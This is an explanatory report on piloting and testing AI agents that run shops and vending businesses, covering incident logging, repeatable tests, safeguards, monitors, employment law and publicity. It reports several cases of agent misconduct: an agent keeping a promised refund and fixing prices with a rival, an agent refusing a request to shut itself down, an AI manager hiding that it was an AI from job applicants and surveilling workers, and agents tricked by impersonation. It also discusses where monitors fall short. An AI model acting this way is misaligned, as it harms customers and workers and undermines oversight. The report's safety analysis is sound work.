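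When the period ends, the group should change one thing at a time. Eight changes a fortnight apart would take sixteen weeks. The group can do part of this work faster in a copy of the shop, by replaying a month of recorded requests with and without each change. It can then introduce the changes that seem to matter into the real shop.

The log should cover every action the agent takes, every reply it gets from its tools and every human intervention. Interventions are easy to miss because they can look like ordinary chat. Andon Labs found that its agents made sensible decisions again when staff or friendly customers reminded them about profit, and the Happy Hour with the $1 Cybertruck ended after somebody asked whether it was affordable. If the log recorded only refunds and restocking, that recovery would look like the agent's own. For each intervention, the log should include who stepped in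 and what the agent was about to do.

The group should take its figures from bank records and stock counts, not from the agent's own reports. In one message about the shop's quarterly goal, Seymour Cash gave a target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, when the gap was actually $12,350.80. Customers' opinions can't replace these records either. In Project Deal, people with the weaker model got worse prices but rated their deals just as fair as people with the stronger model did (4.06 against 4.05 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides).

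Someone should also categorize each incident on the day it happens, while the people involved still remember it. If two people categorize a sample independently and often disagree, the categories are too vague to give reliable counts.

### Turning incidents into repeatable tests

An incident becomes much more useful once the group can repeat it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, each clear enough that two experts would agree on whether the agent had passed. It also advises testing cases where the behaviour would be right, because an agent tuned only to refuse will refuse too much. The café went from one error to the other when it changed models. Some incidents from the shops could become the following pairs of tests.

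| Incident | The agent passes if | Opposite case |
|---|---|---|
| Customer asks for a 99% discount | It sells nothing below cost | A customer offers useful publicity for a free coffee, and the agent weighs the offer |
| Customer offers $1 for $50 of store credit | It refuses | A customer with a valid refund asks for credit instead, and the agent grants it |
| Someone copies a staff member's Slack profile | It checks the account before following orders | The real staff member writes, and the agent complies |
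| Customer wants a contract on January onion prices | It declines or asks a person to check the law | A customer pays now for snacks to arrive in January, and the agent accepts |

The verdict should depend on what the agent did. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. In a shop test, the program should check the price charged and the credit issued, even if the agent's message sounds sensible.

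The rarer the failure has to be, the more repeats the test needs. In the radio test, the 25 trials in which Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played the song are consistent with a true rate of up to about 11%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 such trials. At the token prices assumed earlier, a replay with 60,000 tokens of history and a 1,000-token reply costs about 33 cents, so 300 replays cost just under $100. Because replays from a single moment share one history, replaying ten different moments 30 times each would teach us more about the agent in general.

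Before relying on a copy, the group should replay the model that actually ran the shop and check that it behaves the same way in the copy. OpenAI used this check to separate errors caused by its simulation from those caused by changes in what users asked. The simulation caused a large share of the errors, including the most extreme ones. For coding agents, OpenAI had a language model imitate the replies of the agents' tools. At first, the simulated records passed as real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% after OpenAI gave the imitating model the original record, the files from that time and a store of past tool replies. A rate of 50% would mean nobody could tell the simulated records from real ones. A shop that has saved its wholesalers' emails and stock counts can use them in the same way.

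OpenAI's method simulates only one reply at a time, so it would miss a failure that builds up over days. It also can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and old conversations can't include the new requests that people will invent for a more capable agent.

Andon Labs has used its deployments to revise its simulation on a larger scale, adding hostile suppliers and refund demands in Vending-Bench 2. Epoch AI's summary of the additions does not mention customers who haggle over special orders or pose as staff, although such customers caused much of the trouble in the offices.

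The additions make the simulated year harder, but they don't work as pass-or-fail tests. Only the final balance counts, so an agent that ignores a valid refund request ends with more money than one that pays it. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 that year, far more than any model has averaged. A later model could close much of that gap through better buying and pricing while still refusing to pay refunds. A group that uses the benchmark should therefore count unpaid refunds separately from the balance.

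## Protecting the host organisation and other people affected

A customer who never gets a refund loses real money in a field pilot but not in a simulation. The complaint goes to the host organisation, the company or institution that provides the premises, or the staff and name, for the pilot. A host can cap most of its own losses before the pilot starts. It is harder to protect job applicants, shop workers and strangers who receive the agent's email, most of whom never agreed to take part in an experiment.

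Safeguards also affect what the host can learn from a pilot. They reduce realism least when they act after the agent has decided. If a person stops an order just before payment, the log still records what the agent tried to buy. Removing the agent's ability to order protects the host equally well, but the host then learns nothing about what the agent would buy.

### Money

The agent that sold a Cybertruck for $1 had promised goods costing about $493,000, but by its own count its account held only about $1,001. A small balance limits how much an agent can pay out, but the agent can still promise more than it can afford.

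Anthropic's later rule of collecting payment before ordering closes part of that gap, because customers can no longer request a special item and then refuse to take it. The rule doesn't prevent losses from prices set too low. If a customer pays $5 in advance for a MacBook that costs the shop $1,000, the shop still loses $995. The checkout software should therefore reject any price below cost, whatever the agent has agreed, and record the price the agent tried to charge.

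In Project Vend and at Andon Labs' own machines, a person also had to approve each purchase, so nobody received a $5 MacBook. Andon Labs plans to keep a person in charge of high-stakes actions until it is certain that its models and controls can withstand such tricks. The approval step makes the results less realistic because orders wait until the approver is at work and the shop's profit partly reflects the approver's judgement. A host can recover some of the lost information by keeping a second set of accounts in which every blocked order goes through, but these are only approximate because a large loss would have changed what the agent did next.

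The spending limit also has to cover people who act on what the agent tells them. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes a worker at Andon Market who asked to buy snacks on the company card. Luna, the store's AI manager, agreed and then withdrew its approval, but the worker bought them anyway. A limit set at the bank would still have applied.

### Contracts, permits and wages

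An agent can't be sued, so whoever operates it is responsible for its promises. California's Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows automated programs to form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$812 after its website chatbot misinformed him about a bereavement fare. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

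Courts are reluctant to enforce a price that the buyer must have known was a mistake, so a host would probably not be held to the Cybertruck order. But they may well enforce a $40 price on a $75 hoodie. A host can reduce this risk with a notice that special orders become final only when a person confirms them. The notice may also discourage customers from proposing unusual deals, some of which are worth having, like the café's coffee codes.

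A separate company can also limit the loss. According to News Anyway, Andon Market operates under Vendings and Stuff, a company that Andon Labs owns. Normally an owner can lose only what it has put into such a company. But Andon Labs signed the lease and employs the staff itself, so it remains responsible for the two largest commitments. This leaves Andon Labs more exposed but protects the workers, whose wages don't depend on the shop's bank balance.

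An agent that sets pay can easily break the law without anyone noticing. SUCCESS reports that Luna set women's pay $2 an hour lower than the pay of the man it hired. California's Equal Pay Act forbids paying one sex less for substantially similar work, unless the employer can justify the gap with a factor such as experience. A worker who wins a claim can recover twice the shortfall. If women had covered all 56 of the shop's weekly hours for five months, the shortfall would have been about $2,500 and the award about $4,900, plus interest and legal fees. A person could have checked the rates in a few minutes before the first payday. The trial would have lost almost no realism, because the log would still contain Luna's proposal.

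Safeguards on permits reduce a trial's realism more than some other safeguards do. Andon Labs' founders helped with the permits for Andon Market, which made an unlicensed shop less likely but left little evidence of whether Luna could have obtained them alone. Mona applied for the café's permits itself, and sent officials a sketch of a street it had never seen and emails signed with an employee's name.

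### Data, staff time and reputation

An agent that manages people needs information about them and can misuse it. SUCCESS reports that Luna looked through security footage, saw a worker checking a phone during a slow hour and rewrote the employee handbook. The surveillance is also recorded in the AI incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in an entry titled *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026). The entry also mentions false statements and system errors that led to an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan. A language model writes these entries, and the OECD doesn't present them as its official view.

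The cameras were also useful. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* quotes a log in which Luna saw through the front-door camera that the shop was open and empty after its only worker on duty had gone out. A reasonable compromise is to point cameras at the door and the till, and to let a person decide whether footage can count against a worker. In an office, the agent can have its own Slack channel without access to other conversations or files. It will then know less about its customers than a human shopkeeper would, but it rarely needs to know more to run an office snack shop.

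The agent's demands on staff time also need a limit. One barista complained that the agent, Mona, messaged him through the night. The software could have prevented this by holding non-urgent messages until his shift. The pilot would lose some evidence about how the agent treats people's free time, although the held messages would still show when it tried to send them.

A customer's joke can damage a host's reputation. After a customer jokingly claimed to have $1 million for new language-processing algorithms, the agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's computer science laboratory on behalf of a "client". It presented the vending business as an algorithm-sourcing service and offered to move quickly. A human reviewer stopped the message, which protected the host's reputation, but nobody could then see how the agent would have handled a reply, such as a request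 for a deposit. The reviewer could have written a plausible reply and let the exchange continue, as Andon Labs did when it played the wholesaler in Project Vend.

### Monitors and what they miss

Andon Labs uses language models to check its agents in real time. To save money, it shows each model only a short window of messages, and it overlaps the windows so that an exchange cut off at the end of one can appear whole in the next. For example, if one window covers messages 1 to 20 and the next covers 16 to 35, a suspicious exchange in messages 18 to 21 would appear in full in the second window.

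Checking short windows of messages would miss a false delivery date given in message 5 that comes to light in message 300. Andon Labs therefore also feeds long, overlapping stretches of the history to a reasoning model from time to time. This second check can find a lie that lasted a week, but only after the customer has believed it.

The company also asks each agent to reflect on its goals every day, and lets it write notes after telling it that nobody else can see them. Staff and monitors read them all. This reduces realism only slightly as long as the agent believes what it was told. Andon Labs concedes that a more capable model might realise that people monitor its output, and might then leave out its real motives.

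At Andon Market, according to News Anyway, a separate system continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff, who can intervene through Slack. The system can check only the rules it has been given. Luna wrote the attendance policy itself and then lost track of it, so months of breaches would probably have raised no alert unless someone had copied the policy into the instructions. A host can fix this by giving the system every policy the agent adopts and sending the alerts to staff rather than to the agent.

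A person stopped both the MIT email and the MacBook orders, although Andon Labs calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage" in its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*. The company's case is stronger for large networks, since it has said that staff could check nearly every customer conversation only while it had few machines. A first-time host with one machine can and should still read most of what its agent writes.

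### The morale of people who work with the agent

Fortune (2026) describes a Boston Consulting Group study in which nearly a third of managers in the United States, Canada and the European Union presented AI as a teammate or employee. Workers were more likely to blame these AI "employees" for mistakes, and according to the article, the practice made people worse at their own jobs. A host can reduce that risk by introducing the agent as software and naming the person responsible for it. But if the pilot is meant to show how people behave under an AI manager, doing so changes the behaviour it measures.

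Workers at Andon Market gave mixed accounts of working for an AI. One employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had, under a manager who was "a damn near non-entity". His colleague's dismissal didn't unsettle him, and he worried more that the shop made no money. According to a summary in the Russian magazine Profile, a worker interviewed for *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) found working for an AI distasteful and stayed because he needed a job. He also thought the agent was lenient. Both accounts come from people who stayed, and the worker who was dismissed did not answer the magazine's questions.

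Andon Labs protects its staff mainly by employing them directly rather than through the agent. Its launch statement, quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*, promises guaranteed pay, fair wages and full legal protections, and adds, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. For now." The company expects such guarantees to become unworkable as people stop taking part in decisions. Guaranteed pay may also make the trial less realistic, because workers may test a lenient manager's limits more than they would if their wages depended on the shop's sales.

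### People who did not volunteer

The guarantee covers employees, but an agent that opens a shop deals with many other people. Luna found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone and paid them when they finished. They were presumably contractors, so if Luna had made a mistake about payment, they would have had an invoice and nobody obvious to call. A host can give every contractor the name and phone number of a person to call.

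Job applicants had even less protection. News Anyway reports that Luna held about 20 interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each over Google Meet, with its camera off. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, Luna did most of the talking and offered the job to half of the candidates. If both figures are right, it made about ten offers for a shop that employed three people. Il Sole 24 Ore also criticises Luna for not being open about being an AI. When one applicant remarked that the camera was off, Luna replied, "I'm an AI. I have no face!" Applicants who did not raise the subject may have finished the interview without knowing they had spoken to an AI.

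One sentence in the job advertisement saying that applicants would be dealing with an AI agent would have solved this. It might have put some people off, leaving applicants who were unusually comfortable with AI, but anyone hired would have found out anyway. If the researchers wanted to know whether an agent discloses its nature unprompted, they could have tested that on simulated applicants without wasting real people's time.

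The dismissal that Andon Labs made public in August 2026 is harder to judge. Luna's handbook called for a written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, then reduced hours or termination if the lateness continued. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts and on one Sunday opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna excused the lateness each time. When the worker said they would arrive at 10:45, Luna replied that this was "no problem at all", and the worker clocked in at 11:08.

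Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. According to Mint's account of the logs, Luna then proposed a verbal warning because it had no record of an earlier formal step. Staff told it that formal conversations had already taken place and asked it to consider whether the job was right for this person. Petersson conceded that this was a leading question, according to Profile. Luna then recommended dismissal, and staff reviewed the decision and carried it out.

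The reviewers had therefore already steered the decision, so their review was not an independent check. Stan writes that Luna had issued progressive warnings for months, which is hard to reconcile with logs that show no formal step. The warnings may have been the staff's own conversations. Whether they came from Luna matters because the policy counted only unexcused lateness, and a worker whose manager had repeatedly said not to worry could fairly claim to have been excused.

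Petersson told Business Insider that the company would have intervened in an illegal or unethical decision, but he thought this one was warranted. He also thought a human boss would have acted much sooner. This is a good reason to think the outcome was fair, but it doesn't show that the worker had fair warning. Before anyone loses a job, a person who has not been managing the agent should read the log, hear the worker's side and check that somebody gave the worker a clear warning. This would slow the decision, but the agent's original recommendation would remain on record.

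Corbeels (2026), in *AI-Informed Dismissal*, argues that the case exposes gaps in accountability because an AI recommended the dismissal and people shaped and carried it out. The OECD's monitor also classified the dismissal as an AI incident, but *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) gives the reason as the financial harm to the shop, not the harm to the worker.

### The law in California and Sweden

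California employers can generally dismiss a worker without giving a reason, so Andon Labs was probably within its rights. The worker might still have argued that, by setting out steps in a handbook, the company had promised to follow them.

Since October 2025, regulations from California's Civil Rights Council have explicitly applied the state's ban on employment discrimination to automated decision systems. Employers must keep the related records for four years. The rules don't require an employer to tell applicants that an AI is interviewing them. California's older law on undisclosed bots covers attempts to sell something or influence a vote, so it hardly applies to a job interview. If the agent's software records the call, though, state law generally requires everyone on the call to consent.

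The state's privacy agency has gone further on disclosure. Its regulations took effect in January 2026, and from January 2027 they will require covered businesses to notify people before automated technology replaces human judgement in hiring or dismissing them. The regulations mostly cover businesses with annual revenue above about $26.6 million or data on very large numbers of people, so they will not apply to many small hosts. In October 2025 the governor vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Legislators took up a similar bill in 2026, so a host should check the current law before it opens.

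Swedish law would have made the same dismissal much harder to defend. An employer needs objective reasons to dismiss a permanent employee, and courts usually expect the employee to have had a warning and a chance to improve. The employer also can't rely solely on events it has known about for more than two months. An agent that takes no action on lateness all spring may therefore leave its host with only the most recent incidents to cite.

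European Union law applies in Sweden as well:

- **Disclosure.** Since August 2026, the AI Act has required developers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
- **Hiring and dismissal.** The same Act classes AI systems that recruit, monitor or dismiss workers as high-risk. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027.
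- **Automated decisions.** The General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right, with exceptions, to avoid decisions with serious effects that rest solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this to credit scores that lenders relied on heavily, so a manager who merely signs off an agent's choice may not satisfy it.

Lichtenberg reports that, according to Petersson, the Stockholm café passed a labour inspection, but does not specify what the inspectors examined. If they checked only kitchen safety, the result would not be evidence that the agent's hiring or its night-time messages complied with the law.

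### Simulation can harm outsiders too

Simulation keeps these people out of a test only if it is properly sealed off from the outside world. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. A simulated shop is much less dangerous because its agent is not supposed to attack anything, but the simulation can still be connected to real systems. In Vending-Bench, only the program's design keeps the agents' emails from reaching real wholesalers.

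If a tester connected a working email tool by mistake, a hundred parallel runs that each sent 50 emails would put 5,000 false orders and enquiries in real inboxes, perhaps before anyone checked a log. The tester should block all outside connections by default, allow only the ones the test needs, and send a trial message to their own address to confirm that it doesn't arrive.

### Deciding whether to open

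Before a pilot opens, the host should estimate the worst case and not the likely one:

worst-case loss = daily spending limit × days before anyone notices + stock on site + commitments that continue after closing

An office machine could lose $2,200 over an unsupervised three-day weekend if it has a $200 daily limit and $1,600 of stock. At Andon Market, Luna's $100,000 and up to $270,000 in rent make a possible loss of up to $370,000, before wages or legal claims. The same questions have to cover harm to people, which the formula leaves out.

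| Question | Small office machine | Staffed shop open to the public | Do not open if |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the worst-case loss? | About $2,200 with the limits above | Up to $370,000 at Andon Market, plus wages and claims | The host could not pay it |
| Who bears it? | Mostly the host; customers with unfilled orders | The host, workers, applicants, contractors and suppliers | Someone who has not agreed to the risk could lose money or a job with no person to appeal to |
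| Can it be undone? | Usually, with a refund or a returned order | Not always; a lost job or a leaked salary is hard to repair | An irreversible action needs no human approval |
| Who can stop the agent, and how fast? | A named person at the host and one at the operator | The same, with cover for all opening hours | Nobody has tested the stop |

The last row needs a practical test because the agent may not stop when asked. In a trial with about 25 Fortune journalists, one asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and it refused. The refusal may have been correct, since a customer has no authority to shut a shop. But the host needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on its agreement, such as freezing the card and cutting off its access to email and chat. Staff should rehearse and time this on a weekend night before the opening. If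 the agent can send 20 emails an hour and it takes two hours to reach somebody with the password, the agent could send 40 more emails.

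## Judging what a public demonstration teaches

A group can rehearse a shutdown or count unpaid refunds on an office machine that outsiders never see. Andon Labs also opened a shop on a public street, partly so that people would notice it. Backlund told Observer that the founders hoped to start a wider discussion of what AI can do, ideally before agents take over more jobs. If the shop starts that discussion, any comparison with simulation should include the benefit to the public. If it mainly advertises Andon Labs, the company should count the cost as marketing.

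### What a visitor can learn from a shop

A shop is much easier to understand than a benchmark score. Someone who doesn't know Vending-Bench 2 can't tell whether an average of $11,182 is good. The visitor who wrote iter.ca's *I went to the AI-run store in SF* was struck that the place was real and that anyone could walk in and buy things. Sources opens its article on the shop by asking how AI systems could take over the world if they are "just chatbots". Luna shows that a chatbot with a company card can hire people, but that doesn't settle the question.

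Outsiders can also examine a shop without the operator's help. Reporters can count the customers, compare prices and interview the staff, whereas they usually have to take a benchmark score on trust. They may also notice things they weren't looking for. Axios reports that one customer realised the agent was listening to the conversation when a note on Luna's touchscreen mentioned that a reporter was there.

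Visitors see only a small part of the agent's work, because they deal with it mainly at the checkout. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who wanted an Olipop soda. The clerk couldn't sell it, so the reporter had to pick up a telephone and ask Luna, the store's AI agent, which thought the order was for a lollipop. The reporter compared the experience to using an iPad kiosk, but with more work.

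SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) adds that the goods had no price tags, so customers had to ask Luna what things cost. This makes Andon Market a good exhibit because customers have to deal with the agent, but it probably also reduces sales. Luna may therefore be better at running a shop than its results suggest.

The evidence that visitors learn anything is mostly remarks. Axios found mixed reactions, and some customers had come because they had heard about the experiment. One man whose wife sells art in the shop saw it as a preview of how artists will deal with algorithms, but he already worked in AI. These remarks don't show whether the shop changed anyone's mind.

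METR's first trial and Anthropic's Project Deal also suggest that people can use an AI directly and still misjudge how well it works. Participants in both were wrong about how well the AI had served them, although they had much more at stake than someone buying a soda.

A survey experiment could measure the effect directly. Andon Labs could randomly assign 2,400 people to watch a short film of the shop, read the Vending-Bench results or see nothing, then ask all of them the same questions. With 800 people in each group, the survey would probably detect a difference of seven percentage points in a yes-or-no answer. At an assumed $2 a response, it would cost $4,800, less than a month's rent on the shop.

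To study actual visits, staff could toss a coin to decide whether to question each visitor on the way in or on the way out. That would take longer. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that two customers had come in during the first hour of his shift. At that rate, the shop would need about seven weeks to get 800 answers, even if everyone agreed to take part. That many answers would be enough to detect a difference of about ten percentage points.

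The survey should test knowledge as well as opinion. For example, it could ask people how many of the next 100 orders they expect the agent to get right, and researchers could then compare the guesses with the shop's log. A film of Luna's mistakes might make viewers more worried about AI but their guesses less accurate.

### A warning, an advertisement or both

According to World Journal's *AI管理商店 最後人類員工也被炒了*, which relays the San Francisco Standard, Andon Labs co-founder Backlund said the experiments let people see early what a world with AI managers would be like, so that they can discuss whether they want one and how it would benefit them. In the launch statement quoted by Blooloop, the company denied opening the shop for economic opportunity. It wrote that this future was coming regardless and that it would rather go first while monitoring what happened.

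Barmann wrote in SFist in August 2026 that the shop had no clear purpose except to market Andon Labs, and admitted that his article was helping the company. He also thought the stunt might be an early sign of what ordinary businesses will do.

There is good evidence that Andon Labs benefits from the attention. As Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* notes, the company's business is testing AI, so publicity about its tests also promotes its main product. Andon Market's home page advertises the shop's appearance on the front page of The New York Times. In its Y Combinator profile, the company tells potential recruits that the vending machine in Anthropic's office was "a huge hit".

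The objection became stronger in September 2026, when Andon Labs announced that it would open its platform to other people. The product, Pion, is an agent meant to run any company, with access to email, telephone, banking and a web browser. Slashdot reports that it is a research preview with a waiting list, so it may not earn much yet. Andon Labs says it wants to allow many more real-world experiments than it could run itself.

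That aim is consistent with the founders' earlier statements, but it weakens one of their arguments. They justified going first by promising to monitor every interaction, which is feasible in a shop they run themselves. If hundreds of outsiders put agents in charge of their own companies, Andon Labs would have to monitor all of those companies or abandon the promise. It would also be helping agents spread before the discussion it wanted has taken place. If Pion is meant for research, Andon Labs could support that claim by publishing the incidents from its users' businesses, including the embarrassing ones.

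Andon Labs has already done this with its own shop. It published an account of the dismissal, including its own staff's part in it. Screens in the shop show visitors its sales to the dollar, even though they are poor. Barmann quotes Petersson telling Inc. that developers are increasingly training models to be ruthless, and that letting such models fire people might lead to a future humans don't want.

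This openness doesn't prove that the founders care more about discussion than publicity, because an embarrassing story can attract as much attention as a flattering one. A company can want both, and its motive doesn't change what happened in the shop. The motive matters more for what Andon Labs chooses to measure and publish, which is why the survey would be useful. A company that mainly wanted publicity would have little reason to find out whether its visitors had learned something false.

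### What the coverage keeps and what it loses

The press has mostly covered the comic failures. SFist and Accounting Today both put the candles in their headlines, and Accounting Today also recalled the PlayStation and the live fish from the newsroom trial. Willison remarked that these experiments often produce amusing anecdotes. At the Stockholm café, the baristas set up a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see the strange things Mona had ordered. An order for thousands of napkins makes a better story than a bread order that arrived on time, so readers hear about the errors but not about how many orders went well.

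Backlund complained to Observer that a focus on failures hides how capable the agents are. His point is reasonable, though he has an interest in making it. Coverage can also make the agents look better than they are. PYMNTS ran the headline "Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed" after two weeks of trading, but the café went on to lose money. *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* (Pena, 2026) quoted a founder as saying that Luna was now making a profit, in the same week that The Star reported a $13,000 loss. The quotation may be a slip, but viewers and readers could not have known that.

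A first impression can also last long after the facts have changed. In December 2025, a Slashdot headline described the newsroom machine as having lost hundreds of dollars. In April 2026, another described the same AI as having bankrupted a vending machine, and in September the site introduced Andon Labs by mentioning the machine that "went bankrupt". Pirate Wires also introduced the company by describing the newsroom trial. By then, Luna was running on newer models than the newsroom machine had used.

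The machine in Anthropic's own office had improved a lot since the tungsten cubes. In June 2026, Petersson told Lichtenberg that he didn't think humans could do much better. But he is a chief executive and was speaking at a conference for company executives, and he gave no figures for a machine run by a person. In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' own estimate for a strong human strategy is about four times the best model's average. Both could be true if an office snack machine is much easier to run than the simulated business. Having a person run the office machine for a month under the same rules would help to show whether Petersson is right.

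Readers also tend to treat one striking case as typical. If the average sale at Andon Market was $25, its $20,000 in revenue came from about 800 sales. The misheard soda order was only one of these, so it is almost no evidence of how often Luna mishears customers. etailment suggests that high prices hurt the shop's sales, citing a book that normally costs $25 but that Luna sold for $48. Backlund told Observer that pricing was one of the things Luna did well. A reporter could test both claims in an afternoon by looking up the usual prices of fifty items chosen at random.

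The dismissal is the clearest example. According to etailment, Luna gave no warning for 27 late arrivals, and Andon Labs called its own post "AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire". Yet Stan's headline, which announced that an AI manager had fired its first human worker, suggests a strict boss. Reports also differ on whether any staff remained. World Journal's headline says that Luna dismissed the shop's last human employee, whereas SFGate's report, published a month after the dismissal, mentions one dismissed worker and a clerk still on duty.

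The same mistake can make an agent's success seem more general than it is. Running a snack machine well is weak evidence that an agent could run a supermarket chain. Petersson told Lichtenberg that AI was zero years away from running a vending machine company, perhaps two years from running something like Walmart and five from running health care, but he admitted that the agents did better in simpler businesses and that the shop and café were messier. In a trial with Fortune's staff, an agent lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made and then bought everything the night before the conference.

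### Simulations reach the newspapers too

A group that wants to warn the public may be able to do so with a simulation instead of a real shop. When Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices in the Vending-Bench simulation in early 2026, the story reached general readers through articles such as TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. The details were as vivid as any from the office trials. Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar and then kept the money. It arranged with a rival to sell bottled water at $3, and when another rival ran out of Kit Kats, it raised its own price for them by 75%.

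The simulation also let readers compare models under the same conditions, which a single shop can't do. TechRadar reported final balances of $8,017 for Opus 4.6, $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Opus 4.6, the model with the worst reported conduct, also earned the most, though three balances aren't enough to establish that the misconduct caused the higher earnings.

TechRadar also pointed out that Opus 4.6 had apparently recognised the simulation, which gave readers a reason to dismiss this conduct. The article retold the story of the agent in the blue blazer, so some of the simulation's interest came from the earlier pilot. This suggests that a few well-known real cases can help the public understand many later simulations, and that each additional shop adds less. Andon Market made the front page in April, but a group that opened a similar shop in 2027 might get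 much less attention while paying the same rent.

Journalists could also report how often something happens in simulation if testers gave them the number of runs along with the worst transcript. Outsiders can also rerun Fan and colleagues' benchmark with its published code, which is the closest a simulation comes to letting a reporter attend a trial.

### What an honest demonstration discloses

Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* shows how much a short report can disclose. The company gave an agent a small iPhone app business to run for 24 hours. Near the top, the report names the model, gives its instruction to grow the business as much as possible, and states that the business gained no new revenue and went from 61 users to 66. Some of the figures still need careful reading. The headline gives a loss of $447, but the agent's balance fell only from $350 to $250.50, so the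 larger figure must include something else. The agent also had unlimited tokens and used 320.7 million input tokens. At the token prices assumed earlier, those would cost between $160 and $1,600, which may be more than the business lost.

Accounts of Andon Market disagree on most of the points such a list would settle. *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (Leib, 2026) describes the shop as fully operated by a model. SFGate's reporter thought humans had to rubber-stamp any decision Luna made, and a clerk told IEEE Spectrum it was almost as if he ran the store while an AI kept a checklist. Observer names the model as Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the OECD's incident monitor mentions models from both Anthropic and Google. Axios calls Andon Labs an arm of Anthropic and reports a worker's claim that the two will cover the shop's costs for three years. Observer describes Andon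 Labs as a separate start-up that signed the lease itself, and etailment reports that Andon Labs pays Anthropic for the model.

The losses are just as unclear. World Journal reports a loss of $40,000, which matches the fall in Luna's budget, but the costs worked out earlier imply a loss of at least $64,000, not counting stock. The screens in the shop show visitors the sales but not most of the costs.

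Andon Labs could have answered all of this with a one-page notice by the door.

| What to disclose | What a notice at Andon Market could have stated in mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Human interventions | Andon Labs obtained the permits, stepped in several times over employment law, and reminded Luna of its handbook before one dismissal. Staff carried out the dismissal. |
| Subsidies | Andon Labs signed the lease at $7,500 a month and employs the staff. Any discount or payment from Anthropic is listed here. |
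| Model version | Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the shop at its opening, and Claude Fable 5 was running it by July. |
| Losses | The shop took about $20,000 in five months and spent at least $84,000, not counting stock. |
| Who profits from the attention | Andon Labs sells tests to AI developers, including Anthropic, and is opening its own platform for AI-run companies. |

The first row needs numbers to be useful. "Humans supervise important decisions" could describe a shop where staff step in once a month or one where they correct every order. A monthly count of orders placed, orders that staff changed and decisions that staff prompted would let readers judge how much the agent relied on staff. It would also put the comic failures in proportion by including the orders that went well.

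The operator should give the same information to journalists and to anyone the agent deals with. The press release for the opening announced that Luna was an AI, but Luna was not open about this with suppliers or job applicants, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Some of the people working with Luna therefore had to find out for themselves. Luna told an Andon Labs employee that saying so at the start would confuse candidates and put off good ones, according to Observer.

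## Dividing a budget between pilots and simulation

A pilot can leave the public better informed, though it is hard to put a dollar value on that. Most groups want a test to improve one of their own decisions, such as whether to put an agent in charge of a shop or which model to give it. Before spending anything, the group should write down what it would do without a test and what result would change that choice. If no result would, the test can't pay for itself through that decision, however cheap it is.

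### What a test is worth to one decision

The value of information is how much a group can expect a test to improve the outcome of its decision. Suppose a company is deciding whether to let an agent run a shop (all figures here are invented). Deploying the agent gains $50,000 if it is sound and loses $200,000 if it has a hidden flaw, such as a habit of promising goods it can't afford. A $20,000 pilot finds the flaw 80% of the time, and a $5,000 simulation finds it 30% of the time. Neither raises false alarms.

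If the chance of a flaw is 30%, deploying without a test would lose $25,000 on average, so the company would stay out and end with nothing. After a clean pilot, it would deploy. The agent is sound in 70 cases out of 100, and in another 6 the pilot has missed a flaw. Counting the cancelled launches as zero, the average result is:

0.70 × $50,000 − 0.06 × $200,000 = $23,000

The pilot is therefore worth $23,000, which is $3,000 more than it costs. The simulation would miss the flaw in 21 cases out of 100, and deploying after a clean result would still lose $7,000 on average. The simulation is worth nothing because the company would decide not to deploy regardless of the result.

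If the chance of a flaw is 10%, the company would deploy without a test and gain $25,000 on average. The pilot raises that average to $41,000, so it is worth $16,000, which doesn't cover its cost. The simulation raises the average to $31,000, so it is worth $6,000, which does cover its cost.

| Chance of a flaw | Choice without a test | Value of the $20,000 pilot | Value of the $5,000 simulation | Better purchase |
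|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Deploy | $8,000 | $3,000 | Neither |
| 10% | Deploy | $16,000 | $6,000 | Simulation |
| 20% | Either; both average zero | $32,000 | $12,000 | Pilot |
| 30% | Stay out | $23,000 | $0 | Pilot |
| 40% | Stay out | $14,000 | $0 | Neither |

A test is worth most when the company is least sure which option to choose. The company doesn't need an exact probability to decide which test to buy. With these figures, the simulation is the better purchase if the probability is between about 8% and 15%, and the pilot is better between 15% and 33%. People whose estimates range from 20% to 30% can therefore agree on the pilot without settling on a number.

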